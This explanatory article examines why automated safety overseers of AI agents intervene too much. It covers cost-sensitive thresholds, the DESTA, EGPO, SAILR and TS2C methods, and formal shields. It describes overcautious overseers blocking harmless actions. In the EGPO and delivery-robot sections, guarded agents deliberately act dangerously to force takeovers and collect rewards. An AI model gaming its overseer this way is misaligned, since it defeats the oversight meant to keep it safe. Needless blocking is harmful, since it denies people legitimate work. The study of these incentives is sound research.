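# Why automated safety overseers intervene too much, and how to set and audit their objectives

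## Why an overseer punished only for misses blocks too much

An overseer is a program that watches another agent, called the guarded agent, and can stop, replace or redirect its actions. The guarded agent might be a robot learning to walk, a chat model answering questions or a coding assistant that runs commands on someone's computer. Developers add an overseer when they cannot guarantee that the guarded agent will behave safely by itself. An intervention is any act by which the overseer changes what would have happened, such as blocking an action, taking over the controls, refusing a request or handing the request to a weaker model. The fallback is whatever happens in place of the original action, and a violation is the outcome that the overseer is meant to prevent.

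An overseer can make two kinds of mistake. A false block stops an action that would have done no harm, and a miss lets a harmful action through. A bank's fraud filter makes a false block when it declines a holidaymaker's card at a hotel desk, and a miss when it approves a purchase with a stolen card. The stolen money appears in the bank's accounts, but the trouble caused to the holidaymaker mostly does not. If the bank graded its filter only on stolen money, the results would improve as the filter declined more cards, and would be best if it declined every card.

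Overseers of AI agents make the same mistakes. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a guard that inspects each tool call (a language model's request to run other software) before it runs. A manual review of the guard's 575 wrong judgements on benchmark examples found 307 false alarms and 268 misses. Harmless uses of sensitive tools made up 43.6% of the false alarms. In another 25.7%, the agent had received something suspicious but handled it safely.

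An overseer's objective is the quantity it is trained or designed to minimise. If that quantity counts only misses, the arithmetic of a single decision shows why the overseer blocks too much.

### The rule for one decision

Suppose the guarded agent proposes an action. If the overseer allows it, the action causes a harm of size L with probability p. If the overseer intervenes, the fallback causes the same harm with probability q, and the intervention itself costs c. This intervention cost stands for whatever the intervention destroys, such as finished work, time or a customer's patience. Allowing the action has an expected cost of pL. Intervening has an expected cost of qL + c. Intervening is therefore the cheaper choice when

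(p − q)L > c.

The left side is the average harm the intervention prevents, and the right side is the loss it causes. If the override is perfect, so that q = 0, the rule becomes p > c/L. The ratio c/L is the threshold, the level of risk above which the overseer should step in.

If c is zero, the threshold is also zero, and the overseer intervenes whenever p is positive, even if it is one in a billion. The size of the harm also stops affecting the decision, so the overseer treats a slight chance of a spilled coffee the same as a slight chance of an explosion.

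The rule is much older than current AI systems. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives its general form for classifiers whose errors have unequal costs, which is to choose the label with the lowest expected cost. In one example, a bank decides whether to approve card payments. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 in annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. On those figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment once the chance of fraud passes about 3.8%, even though most payments at that level of risk are legitimate.

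Elkan also requires that a wrong label be penalized more than a right one. If a false alarm is penalized no more than correctly letting something pass, while a miss is still penalized more than a catch, the best policy is to raise the alarm every time. This is the case for an overseer punished only for misses.

A parallel line of work starts with *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), which gives the best rule for a classifier that may decline to answer. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives a version in which the classifier should decline whenever the expected penalty for answering exceeds a fixed penalty for declining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) expresses the same rule as a level of confidence. If the penalty is 1 for an error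 and 0.2 for declining, the classifier answers only when it is more than 80% sure. If there is no penalty for declining, it answers only when it is certain.

A developer can get a sensible threshold without setting a penalty for refusing. Franc and colleagues prove that two other ways of posing the problem lead to the same kind of rule. The developer can cap the error rate on the cases the classifier answers and maximize how many it answers, or fix the share of cases it must answer and minimize the errors among them. Both approaches discourage refusal. Without that pressure, a classifier can improve its accuracy by answering only the easiest cases, as Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) point out in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*. They consider a model that hardly ever answers to be as inadequate for practical use as one that nearly always answers and is often wrong.

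### Five actions at four prices

If a harm has size L = 100 and an override always prevents it, blocking five proposed actions with harm probabilities of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 prevents expected harms of 0, 0.1, 1, 10 and 50, respectively. The overseer blocks an action when the expected harm prevented is greater than c.

| Intervention cost c | Actions blocked | Their values of p | Expected harm let through | Expected false blocks |
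|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 | 0 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.1, 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.5 | 11.1 | 0.5 |

If nobody intervened, the five actions would cause an expected harm of 61.1. Raising c from 0 to 0.5 allows one more action and adds 0.1 to the expected harm, which is less than 0.2% of that total.

None of these rows is wrong in itself, because the overseer blocks too much only if interventions have a real cost that its objective leaves out. If each block really costs 5, the overseer with c = 0 makes four blocks that cost 20 and prevent 61.1, a net gain of 41.1. Blocking only the two riskiest actions would cost 10 and prevent 60, a net gain of 50. If each block really costs 20, the same four blocks cost 80 and still prevent only 61.1, so the people this overseer protects would be better off without it, even though it missed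 no violations.

*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) compares nine rules for deciding when to override a tool-using agent. The rules that intervened more often tended to do worse on the agent's tasks, with a correlation of −0.77. Nine rules is a small sample, and the correlation does not show that frequent intervention was the only cause of the worse results. The paper also makes a more direct comparison, between a controller that stayed active throughout each task and the same controller with a rule for when to stop. Adding the stopping rule lowered the intervention rate to about 0.23 and raised the overall score by 0.034.

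### Limits of the argument

When p = 0, the overseer incurs no penalty whether it allows the action or intervenes, so it is indifferent. An objective that penalizes only misses therefore gives an overseer no reason to block actions that carry no risk, and something else must determine whether it does.

An action's estimated risk p can be above zero because few real actions are perfectly safe, or because the estimate is wrong. Many statistical methods never return a probability of exactly zero. Laplace smoothing, which Elkan discusses, in effect adds one imaginary case of each outcome to the record. An action that has gone well in all 998 recorded cases then gets an estimated risk of 1 in 1,000, and an overseer with c = 0 blocks it.

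Some designs deliberately overestimate the probability of harm. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare their approach to a committee of experts whose theories all fit the data equally well. One expert is right, but nobody knows which, so the safe course is to go by the one who predicts the most harm, with an adjustment when some theories are more plausible than others. Under the paper's assumptions and with enough data, the resulting estimate is at or above the true probability of harm. That is useful if the aim is a guarantee, but it can also make harmless actions look risky.

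Estimation error is a problem at any threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities it uses contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of data. The problem is worst at c = 0, where even a tiny overestimate of the probability of harm can trigger a block.

Finally, the overseer may block in a tie simply by convention. When the two expected costs are equal, Elkan's formula assigns the positive label, and the version of Chow's rule in Charoenphakdee and colleagues abstains. Franc and colleagues note that either choice is equally good in that case. A programmer who copies the usual formula and sets c to zero will get an overseer that blocks everything, including the action with p = 0.

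Any positive charge for intervening breaks the tie in favor of not intervening, and it need not make the system less safe. *The Oversight Game* (2025) proves this for a model with a penalty for violations and small charges for asking and for overseeing. If the penalty is large enough, every optimal policy is safe and has the lowest charges of any safe policy. The proof assumes that every unsafe policy has some minimum chance of causing a violation. For example, if the charges add up to 1 per step, each step counts 1% less than the one before, and the minimum chance is 1%, the penalty has to exceed 10,000.

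The override may also be fallible. A car that brakes hard to avoid a shadow may cause a collision behind it. If q = 0.02 in the example above and c stays at zero, intervening makes matters worse for the three safest actions, so the overseer blocks two actions instead of four. Doctors face a similar choice when deciding whether to give antibiotics for a sore throat that may not be bacterial. In the threshold model that *How do physicians decide to treat* examines, a doctor treats only above the probability of disease at which treating and waiting are equally attractive, because the treatment has harms of its own. But if the developer's objective counts only violations that the overseer let through, and not those that followed its own interventions, the overseer loses this reason for restraint because q drops out of the calculation.

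The guardrail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) includes the comparison with the fallback. It withholds an answer when the predicted log-odds of harm from releasing it exceed those from abstaining by more than a set threshold. (The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p).) This measures relative risk, whereas the rule above uses the difference between the risks. If releasing an answer raises the risk from 0.0001 to 0.001, the excess in log-odds is about 2.3. If it raises the risk from 0.4 to 0.5, the excess is only about 0.4, even though withholding the answer would prevent roughly a hundred times as much harm. As the risk of abstaining approaches zero, the excess for any fixed positive risk from releasing the answer grows without limit. The guardrail could therefore still block very small risks when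 it predicts that abstaining is almost perfectly safe.

A high rate of false blocks does not prove that the objective is bad either. If L in the example rises from 100 to 1,000,000 and c stays at 20, the threshold falls to 0.00002, and the overseer again blocks four actions out of five, this time for good reason. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses this logic to explain why the body's defences so often go off needlessly. If running from a noise uses 100 calories and a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. When the chance is 1%, there is no lion in 99 flights out of 100. The dispute in such a case is about whether the figure for L is believable. Better information also helps, because it reduces false alarms without reducing safety.

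Any objective that tolerated no misses would still lead to some false blocks. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves this for guardrails that decide which programs an agent may run. If danger depends on a program's behaviour, no algorithm can block every dangerous program without also blocking some harmless ones. The proof does not establish how many harmless programs must be blocked, and it allows for a guardrail that blocks very few.

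The one-shot rule also treats each decision in isolation. An overseer that can take control repeatedly has to account for later harms as well. *DESTA* (Mguni, Islam and colleagues, 2021) penalizes its overseer by a fixed amount for each takeover.

### A bad optimum and movement over time

People who say that overseers "drift" towards too much intervention may mean that the best policy under the stated objective already intervenes too much, or that the overseer intervenes more over time. The formula shows only the first problem, a bad optimum, because it does not include time.

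A bad optimum is easy to confuse with drift. An overseer that starts training with a random policy and no penalty for intervening will probably intervene more as training goes on, because it is approaching an optimum that was bad from the start. On a graph this looks like drift, but the rise stops once the overseer reaches that optimum. An overseer with a well-chosen penalty can also come to intervene more, for instance because it learns outcomes only for the actions it allowed, so errors in its risk estimates for blocked actions go uncorrected. Or the guarded agent may have become more dangerous, in which case more intervention is right. Replaying the same set of actions to earlier and later versions of the overseer rules out changes in the agent as the explanation. Changing the objective fixes a bad optimum, while an overseer whose estimates have become inaccurate may only need better data.

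People's standards can actually change over time. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) found that when threatening faces became rare, participants began to see neutral faces as threatening. A human overseer who did the same would begin to see harmless actions as violations once real violations became rare.

The effect can also be reversed. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025), novices and medical professionals had to pick out abnormal blood cells, whose share fell from 50% to 20% partway through. When participants were told after each answer whether it was correct, they became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal as abnormal cells grew rarer. Without that feedback, they showed little or no such shift.

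A learning program also doesn't necessarily copy the human habit of widening a category as it becomes rare. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network on sequences in which one category became scarce. On a test with the same imbalance, it recognised nearly every member of the common category but only 61% of the rare one. They observe that models trained for accuracy generally lean towards the common category unless someone weights the errors differently. An overseer that learned this way would tend to miss more violations if they became rare.

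## A safety agent that pays for each takeover

DESTA is a reinforcement-learning method that gives its overseer a fixed penalty for every takeover. A reinforcement-learning program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward over time, and the rule it uses to choose actions is called its policy. Trial and error can be dangerous when the errors are physical. Mguni and colleagues give the example of a flying robot that tries high speeds and crashes beyond repair.

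A common approach to safety is to subtract a penalty for violations from the reward, so that a single program must balance the task against safety. DESTA instead uses two programs, a task agent (the guarded agent) that learns only to earn the task's reward and a safety agent (the overseer) that learns only to avoid violations. The safety agent gets no reward for success at the task, so the penalty for each takeover is the main thing that keeps it from intervening.

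### How DESTA decides whose action runs

Each step of training goes as follows:

1. The task agent proposes an action. While it is learning, it sometimes picks one at random in order to explore.
2. The safety agent proposes its own action for the same situation, with no randomness.
3. A third policy, which also works for the safety agent, outputs 0 to let the task agent's action run or 1 to replace it.
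4. The environment returns a task reward and a violation cost for the action that ran, and all three policies learn from the result.

The task agent collects the task reward even when the safety agent chose the action. Only the safety agent pays for the takeover. It tries to maximize the expected value of

Σ γ^t (−L_t − c·I_t).

Here L_t is the violation cost at step t, and I_t is 1 if the safety agent takes over at that step and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ is a little below 1, so later costs count for slightly less.

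The decision to take over rests on a comparison of two forecasts. Let V(s) be the best total that the safety agent can expect from state s onwards. If it takes over now with its best available action b, and then carries on as usual, it can expect

M V(s) = max over b of [−L(s, b) − c + γ·E V(s′)],

where s′ is the next state and E stands for the average over the states that might come next. Mguni and colleagues call M the intervention operator. If the safety agent leaves the task agent in charge for this step, it can expect

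W(s) = average over a of [−L(s, a) + γ·E V(s′)],

where a ranges over the actions that the task agent might propose. The safety agent should take control when M V(s) is greater than W(s), which means that a takeover must lower the expected future costs by more than c. If those costs are 12 under the task agent and 4 after a takeover, the saving is 8, so the safety agent steps in when c is 5 but not when c is 10. This is the rule for a single decision, (p − q)L > c, with the harm extended to everything that may follow, including the charges for later takeovers.

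When c = 0, the safety agent has a reason to take over whenever that would reduce expected violations at all. If it can choose from the same actions as the task agent, its best choice is never worse than the average of the task agent's choices, so M V(s) is at least as large as W(s) in every state. The two are equal only where everything the task agent might do is as safe as the best alternative. In the paper's second version of the condition, the safety agent takes over whenever M V(s) = V(s). Since V(s) is the larger of the two forecasts, this holds in every state when c = 0, and the safety agent takes control at every step. Any positive c prevents this in states that carry no risk. A safety agent with fewer available actions might still hold back at c = 0, but only where its options are more dangerous than the task agent's.

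In practice, DESTA trains the third policy with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm instead of computing this comparison directly. The comparison requires accurate forecasts, which the program is still learning, and Mguni and colleagues found that learning the forecasts and the takeover rule together was unstable. The policy's reward at each step is −L, or −L − c if it chose a takeover.

The paper's algorithm listing subtracts c for a takeover, but a sentence in the text mistakenly adds it. A developer who followed that sentence would reward the overseer for intervening. With c = 5 and 100 steps without danger, the overseer would earn 500 (ignoring the discount) by taking over every time and nothing by leaving the task agent alone. The first version of the paper sets the penalty to a constant multiplied by the safety agent's action, so a takeover whose action is zero would carry no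 penalty, although the paper requires a positive penalty for every takeover.

### What the experiments say about the charge

The first version of the paper tests planning in a T-shaped corridor. One branch ends in a reward of 50 and the other in a reward of 100, but each square of the second branch has a 10% chance of a violation, which carries a penalty of 100. The safety agent has to steer the task agent into the safer branch before any violation occurs.

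The corridor also shows a weakness of the objective. Suppose the dangerous branch is four squares long. Its expected violation cost is then 40, less than the 50 of extra reward at its end. If a unit of reward is worth as much as a unit of violation cost, the dangerous branch is the better choice. The safety agent would still divert the task agent whenever the charges for doing so came to less than 40, because its objective doesn't include the lost reward. The charge c has to stand in for that loss, but it stays the same however much reward a takeover loses.

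The later version replaces the corridor with a test called Shortest Safe Route. Reaching the goal adds 100, each step subtracts 5, and a hazard subtracts 100 with probability 0.5. The best return without a violation is 70, which a six-step route would earn. Mguni and colleagues ran the test with five random seeds (separate training runs with different random choices) and set c to 5. Avoiding the hazard once raises the expected return by 50, so a single takeover that does so is worthwhile at any charge below 50. Overseers with c = 1 and c = 40 would both make that takeover, so a test with such a large hazard can reveal little about the right charge.

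The second experiment uses Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to land between two flags. Mguni and colleagues counted a violation whenever the craft drifted beyond a fixed horizontal distance from the centre. DESTA scored higher than all the algorithms they compared it with and had the lowest total violation cost during training. Most of its takeovers came early in each attempt. A third experiment, on a grid called Frozen Lake, maps where the safety agent intervened, so readers can check whether takeovers cluster around the hazards. The experiment uses only one charge, 0.1, so it doesn't show how far takeovers would spread if the charge were lower.

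None of the experiments, including those in the appendix, varies c within an environment. The appendix lists one value for each: 5 for Shortest Safe Route, 0.5 for Lunar Lander, 0.1 for Frozen Lake and 0.5 for a simulated robot among moving hazards. The experiments compare DESTA with other learning algorithms, which differ from it in several ways, so its advantage might come from the charge, from having a separate policy for safety, or from the lack of randomness in the safety agent's actions. The mathematics supports the paper's claim that the charge makes takeovers selective, but the experiments do not isolate the effect. A direct test would train the same system at several values of c, including zero, and measure takeovers, violations and task reward at each.

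### A cap in place of a price

A developer who can't decide how large a penalty to set for each takeover could limit the number of takeovers instead. *Timing is Everything* (Mguni, Sootla and colleagues, 2022) studies both options for an agent whose own actions are penalized, such as an investor who pays a fee for each trade. Its system, LICRA, has one policy that proposes an action and another that decides whether to carry it out or do nothing. The basic version penalizes each action, while the budget version makes each action draw on a fixed budget. A special case of the budget version allows at most k actions in total. The paper proves that the agent stays within its budget with probability 1.

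LICRA does not oversee another agent, but the idea applies to oversight if "do nothing" means leaving the guarded agent alone. A cap on takeovers and a penalty for each one then behave differently when the level of danger changes. Suppose an overseer faces five actions, each of which could cause a harm of 100, and its override always works.

| Chance of harm per action | Blocks at a price of 5 | Expected harm let through | Blocks under a cap of 2 | Expected harm let through |
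|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 150 |

On the quiet day, the capped overseer uses both of its blocks to prevent an expected harm of only 0.2, because unused blocks are worth nothing to it. On the dangerous day, it runs out of blocks. The overseer that is penalized for each block adjusts to both days. While blocks are scarce, a cap acts something like a penalty, because a block used now is not available later. That implied penalty falls to zero once the overseer has at least as many blocks left as decisions.

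A cap on takeovers is easier to explain and enforce than a penalty for each one, and it makes sense where interventions use a limited resource, such as a human reviewer's time. It is risky as a safety measure because the guarded agent can become more dangerous after the developer sets the limit. A developer could combine a penalty with a high cap, so that the penalty guides ordinary decisions and the cap limits interventions by an overseer that has gone badly wrong.

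### When being overridden pays

DESTA penalizes the overseer for each takeover but does not change the guarded agent's incentives. If the overseer is good at the task, the guarded agent can benefit from being overridden. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports this problem with a simulated car. Its method, EGPO, pairs a learner with an expert driving program trained beforehand. Whenever the learner proposes an action, the system checks how likely the expert would be to do the same. If the likelihood is below a threshold η, the expert drives for that step.

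The learner earns reward for progress towards its destination and a bonus of 20 for arriving, whether it or the expert is driving. It can therefore score well in training by acting dangerously so that the expert takes over, but it does badly once the expert is removed.

Peng and colleagues respond by requiring the learner to keep the expected number of steps under expert control to at most 20 per episode, where an episode can last up to 1,500 steps. The learner maximizes its reward minus a penalty of λ times the excess over 20. λ rises when the learner exceeds the limit and falls when it stays below. Simple updates made λ swing too far in both directions, so the researchers used a controller from engineering that also accounts for the accumulated excess and how fast the excess is changing.

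They trained the learner on 100 road scenes for about 200,000 steps, or roughly 11 hours of driving, and repeated this with five random seeds. They then tested it without the expert on 50 unseen scenes. The violation cost counts crashes and similar failures per episode.

| Driver in the test | Return | Violation cost | Share of successful trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert | 392 | 1.26 | 86% |
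| EGPO | 388 | 0.56 | 85% |
| EGPO with the task reward set to zero | 380 | 0.43 | 79% |
| EGPO without the intervention limit | 38 | 1.00 | 0% |
| A learner that copies recordings of the expert | 362 | 0.13 | 57% |

The learner nearly matched the expert's success rate with the limit in place. When the researchers removed only the limit, takeovers became extremely frequent and the learner drove straight for the edge of the road. This is much better evidence than DESTA provides, because the rest of the system stayed the same.

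In the run with no task reward, the learner still completed 79% of its trips, even though its only training signal was whether the expert had stepped in. A penalty for being overridden is therefore an effective training signal, and it trains the learner to follow whatever the overseer enforces. If the overseer intervenes in harmless manoeuvres, the learner will give those up too.

The charge does nothing to make the overseer more selective. The developer chooses η, and the paper's safety guarantee favours a high value. It bounds the expected discounted number of failures during training by

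(ε/(1 − γ)) · (1 + 1/η + γK/(1 − γ)),

where ε is the highest chance that the expert acts unsafely at any step, and K measures how wide a range of actions the expert accepts. Raising η shrinks both 1/η and K, so the guarantee always improves with more intervention. The learner's performance does not. It fell as η rose above 0.05, because the learner had less freedom to explore. At η = 1 the expert did all the driving, which drove λ so high that it damaged the training. Anyone who set η by the guarantee alone would end up with an overseer that intervenes too much, and the learner would bear the cost.

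### Ending the episode at a takeover

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) describes a more direct way to keep the learner from benefiting from takeovers. When the overseer in its system, SAILR, steps in, a backup policy brings the robot to safety. In training, the learner's episode ends at that point with a reward of −1, and the learner gets no reward for what the backup policy does next. Other rewards lie between 0 and 1, and entering an unsafe state earns 0, so a takeover leaves the learner worse off than a real accident at the same moment.

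The overseer's rule also takes the quality of the fallback into account. Let Q(s, a) be the estimated discounted probability of ending up in an unsafe state if the learner takes action a and the backup policy then takes over. The overseer intervenes when

Q(s, a) − Q(s, backup) > η.

The left side is the extra risk of the learner's action compared with the backup's. It corresponds to p − q in the rule for a single decision, and η corresponds to c/L. Suppose the robot is already falling, and the risk is 0.92 with the learner's action and 0.91 with the backup's. With a margin of 0.05, the overseer does not intervene, because the backup would reduce the risk by only 0.01. A rule that blocked every action with a risk above 0.1 would intervene despite the small benefit.

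Wagener and colleagues prove a bound on what the interventions cost the learner. Its return can fall short of the best policy's by at most

(2/(1 − γ)) · P + ε,

where P is the probability that the overseer would have overridden the best policy at some point, and ε here stands for how far the learner is from the best it could do under the modified rewards. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. If the overseer would interrupt the best policy 1% of the time, the learner could lose up to 2 points, plus ε. P comes close to a direct measure of overcaution, at least when the best policy is itself safe. But the overseer is not trying to minimize P, so the result tells a developer how much an overcautious overseer might cost without giving the overseer a reason to change.

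The safety guarantee again favours a strict overseer. The margin η raises the bound on the learner's probability of failure by at most η/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, that is 0.1 for a margin of 0.001. For a margin of 0.01 it is 1, which makes the guarantee empty because no probability exceeds 1. A developer who wants a useful guarantee over a long task therefore has to set η close to zero, and at η = 0 the overseer steps in for any extra risk. Better estimates can make the overseer less restrictive without a larger margin. Among the safest rules with η = 0, the one that uses the safest possible backup policy and correct estimates of its risk leaves the learner the most room to explore before a takeover.

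Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated robots. The first, a simple robot trained with ten random seeds, earned reward for circling at speed inside a restricted area. The second, trained with eight seeds, had to run while keeping one part of its body within a range of heights. They deliberately made the overseer cautious by giving it a penalty that rose as the robot approached danger, instead of one that counted only actual violations. On the running robot, SAILR committed orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than the methods they compared it with, and afterwards it performed comparably to CPO, an established method for learning under safety constraints.

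One version of the overseer used a simple rule based on the predicted height of the body part after the next action. With this rule, the running robot had no violations in training but was consistently unsafe once the overseer was removed. Wagener and colleagues think the rule probably rejected every action in some states. A penalty for being overridden teaches safe behaviour only if the agent can avoid it, so their proof requires at least one acceptable action in every state. An agent that reaches a state without one is penalised whatever it does, and the reward it collects on the way may even make going there worthwhile.

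### Disagreement and loss of value

EGPO's overseer intervenes when the learner does something the expert probably wouldn't. That makes sense if the expert is nearly always right. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) considers the case where the expert isn't. In its example, a car is stuck behind a slow vehicle. The learner tries to overtake, but the overseer would keep following. An overseer that acts on any disagreement takes over each time the learner pulls out, so the car never overtakes.

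Their method, TS2C, has the teacher intervene only when the student's action would lose value:

V(s) − average over a of Q(s, a) > ε.

V(s) is the return the teacher expects if it drives from now on. Q(s, a) is the return it expects if the student's action a runs first and the teacher drives afterwards, and ε is the loss the teacher tolerates. Suppose the teacher would keep following the car ahead, with an expected return of 50, and ε is 5. If the student pulls out to overtake and the expected return is 60, the teacher lets the student go ahead. If the student swerves towards the kerb and the expected return drops to 20, the teacher takes over.

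This changes the overseer's incentive as well as the student's. In DESTA, the developer has to guess the loss that a takeover causes and include it in c. TS2C's overseer compares the estimated values of the student's action and its own, so it is less likely to take over when the student's action is useful. If safety matters separately from reward, the developer can first subtract a multiple of the violation cost from the reward. The overseer will then accept some extra risk in exchange for enough extra reward, which the developer may or may not want.

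Xue and colleagues prove that the combined return of student and teacher during training can fall below the teacher's own by at most (1 − β)ε/(1 − γ), where β is a weighted share of the steps on which the teacher intervenes. With β = 0.2, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that limit is 8 points. They found no limit on how far the combined return can rise above the teacher's under this rule. When the teacher intervenes based on disagreement with the student, its own return also sets an upper limit on the combined return, so a mediocre teacher holds the student back.

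The experiments used the same driving simulator as EGPO, with teachers of high, medium and low skill and four random seeds. TS2C's students converged within 200,000 steps whichever teacher they had. EGPO's students did much worse with the medium and low-skilled teachers. TS2C's intervention rate dropped quickly once the student began to drive, while EGPO's stayed high. On three other simulated control tasks, EGPO did best at balancing a pendulum but did poorly on a hopping robot and a walking one.

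Two other parts of TS2C work against its restraint. The first is that the teacher estimates value with several neural networks and also takes over when their estimates for the student's action differ too much, which suggests an unfamiliar situation. The second subtracts λ from the student's reward on the step before each takeover. Like EGPO's penalty, this stops the student from relying on the teacher. But it applies whatever caused the takeover, so a student that enters an unfamiliar situation is penalized for the teacher's uncertainty as if it had made a mistake. The teacher receives no penalty for taking over when it is uncertain.

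### Who should pay for an intervention

A charge on the overseer and a charge on the guarded agent correct different incentives, and neither can replace the other. Suppose a delivery robot can take a quick route worth 10, with a 0.1% chance of a harm of 100, or a slow route worth 6 with no risk. The quick route has an expected harm of 0.1, so it is better by 3.9.

If only the robot is penalized, say 5 for each takeover, an overseer with c = 0 blocks the quick route every time. The robot soon learns to take the slow one, which makes each trip worth 3.9 less than it could be. Takeovers fall to zero, so the record shows an overseer that hardly ever intervenes, even though it is as strict as it was at the start. Penalizing the overseer 5 per takeover solves this, because it will no longer step in to prevent an expected harm of 0.1.

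Suppose that only the overseer receives a penalty for each takeover. The robot can manage only the slow route by itself, but after a takeover a skilled backup program completes the quick route and the robot gets the credit. The robot can therefore earn 10 by driving at a wall to force a takeover, instead of 6 by taking the slow route. The overseer is right to step in each time, because a crash carries a penalty of 100. Raising the overseer's takeover penalty would not help until it exceeded 100, and then the overseer would let the robot crash. Penalizing the robot more than 4 per takeover, or denying it credit for the backup's work, would remove this incentive.

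A developer who penalizes the guarded agent for takeovers therefore can't judge the overseer by how often it intervenes. In EGPO, takeovers became rarer as the learner came to choose actions the expert would accept, which could mean that it was driving better or only that it was driving more like the expert. Peng and colleagues' tests without the overseer help to distinguish the two. The learner that only copied the expert's recordings had the lowest violation cost, but it averaged 15 km/h and completed 57% of its trips. EGPO's learner averaged 27.5 km/h and completed 85%, so its safety didn't come simply from driving timidly. TS2C provides stronger evidence, because its students later earned more reward than their imperfect teachers in scenes with no teacher to intervene.

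## Shields that forbid more than they need to

The safety agents and teachers in DESTA, EGPO and TS2C use learned policies or estimates to decide when to take over. A shield is an overseer that a program computes in advance from a formal safety rule and a model of the environment. If the model is right, the guarded agent can never break the rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to build a shield for an agent that learns by trial and error. This shield has no penalty for intervening, but it is meant to forbid only actions that could endanger safety. How closely it meets that aim depends on the model.

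### How a shield is built

The construction has four steps:

1. The designer writes the safety rule in temporal logic, a language for statements about what must hold at every moment. A program turns the rule into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads events one by one and enters an error state when they break the rule.
2. The designer writes a second automaton, called the abstraction, which describes how the environment can respond to each action. It can leave out detail, but it has to allow for everything the real environment might do.
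3. A program combines the two automata into a game. In each round the environment produces an observation and the agent chooses an action. The program then finds the winning region, which contains every state from which the agent can avoid the error state forever, whatever the environment does.
4. In each state, the shield allows exactly those actions that are certain to keep the game inside the winning region.

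The shield can give the agent this list before it chooses, or it can check the agent's choice afterwards and replace it if necessary.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second, and up to 1 litre flows out. After each switch, the valve must keep its setting for three seconds. The resulting shield forbids the agent to open the valve when the level is above 93, because three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres. At level 94 an overflow might be very unlikely, but the shield must prevent it because it is possible under the model.

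### What minimal interference is relative to

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far, the action would create a risk of violation that the agent could not later remove. The real environment need not be that one, and the risk can be arbitrarily small. In terms of the rule for a single decision, the shield sets the intervention cost to zero and blocks whenever p could be positive.

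Suppose the pipe in the example never delivers more than 1 litre a second. The agent could then safely open the valve at level 96. A shield built for a flow of up to 2 litres a second would still forbid it, and the theorem would still hold.

An abstraction can also cause false blocks by merging situations that differ. For example, suppose a robot moves along a row of four cells, numbered 1 to 4, with a pit beyond cell 4. At each step it can go left, go right or stay. Cell 4 is a sheet of ice that slopes towards the pit, so if the robot enters it, it slides into the pit whatever it does next. The robot's job is to collect a parcel from cell 3.

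With an exact model, the winning region is cells 1, 2 and 3, and the shield blocks only the move from 3 to 4. If the designer merges cells 3 and 4 to keep the model small, every action from the merged cell might end in the pit, because the robot might be on the ice. The merged cell is therefore no longer in the winning region, and the shield has to keep the robot from entering it.

| Move | What really happens | Exact model | Cells 3 and 4 merged |
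|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | No danger | Allowed | Allowed |
| 2 to 3 | No danger, since the robot can stay or go back | Allowed | Blocked |
| 3 to 4 | The robot slides into the pit | Blocked | Never arises |

The robot can no longer collect the parcel. But the second shield also interferes minimally by the theorem's standard, because its abstraction fits a world in which going right from cell 2 puts the robot on the ice. Neither shield has allowed a safety violation, so counting violations would not distinguish them.

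Designers merge states because exact models take a lot of computation. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) explain in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that the computation needed to build a shield in advance grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The simplifications that make it manageable can leave the agent unable to find its best policy. They instead analyse only the situations that the agent is about to reach, while it is on its way there. In their tests, this took less than a second when looking up to 17 steps ahead. An earlier team needed about six hours to compute a shield in advance for a similar problem, looking 10 steps ahead. Some over-blocking therefore comes from limited computing power, and designers can reduce it without accepting more risk.

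The phrase "minimal interference" also means different things in different papers. In *Safety Through Permissibility*, Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024) claim minimal interference for a shield that blocks unsafe actions and safe actions that cannot lead to the best result. Under Alshiekh and colleagues' definition, that shield interferes more than it has to.

### Shields that accept some risk

In many environments no action is perfectly safe, and over a long enough run a violation becomes almost certain. A probabilistic shield therefore looks only a fixed number of steps ahead. For each action, it computes the lowest achievable probability of a violation within those steps, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. Könighofer and colleagues mention a stricter version that blocks an action if any later behaviour could make it too dangerous.

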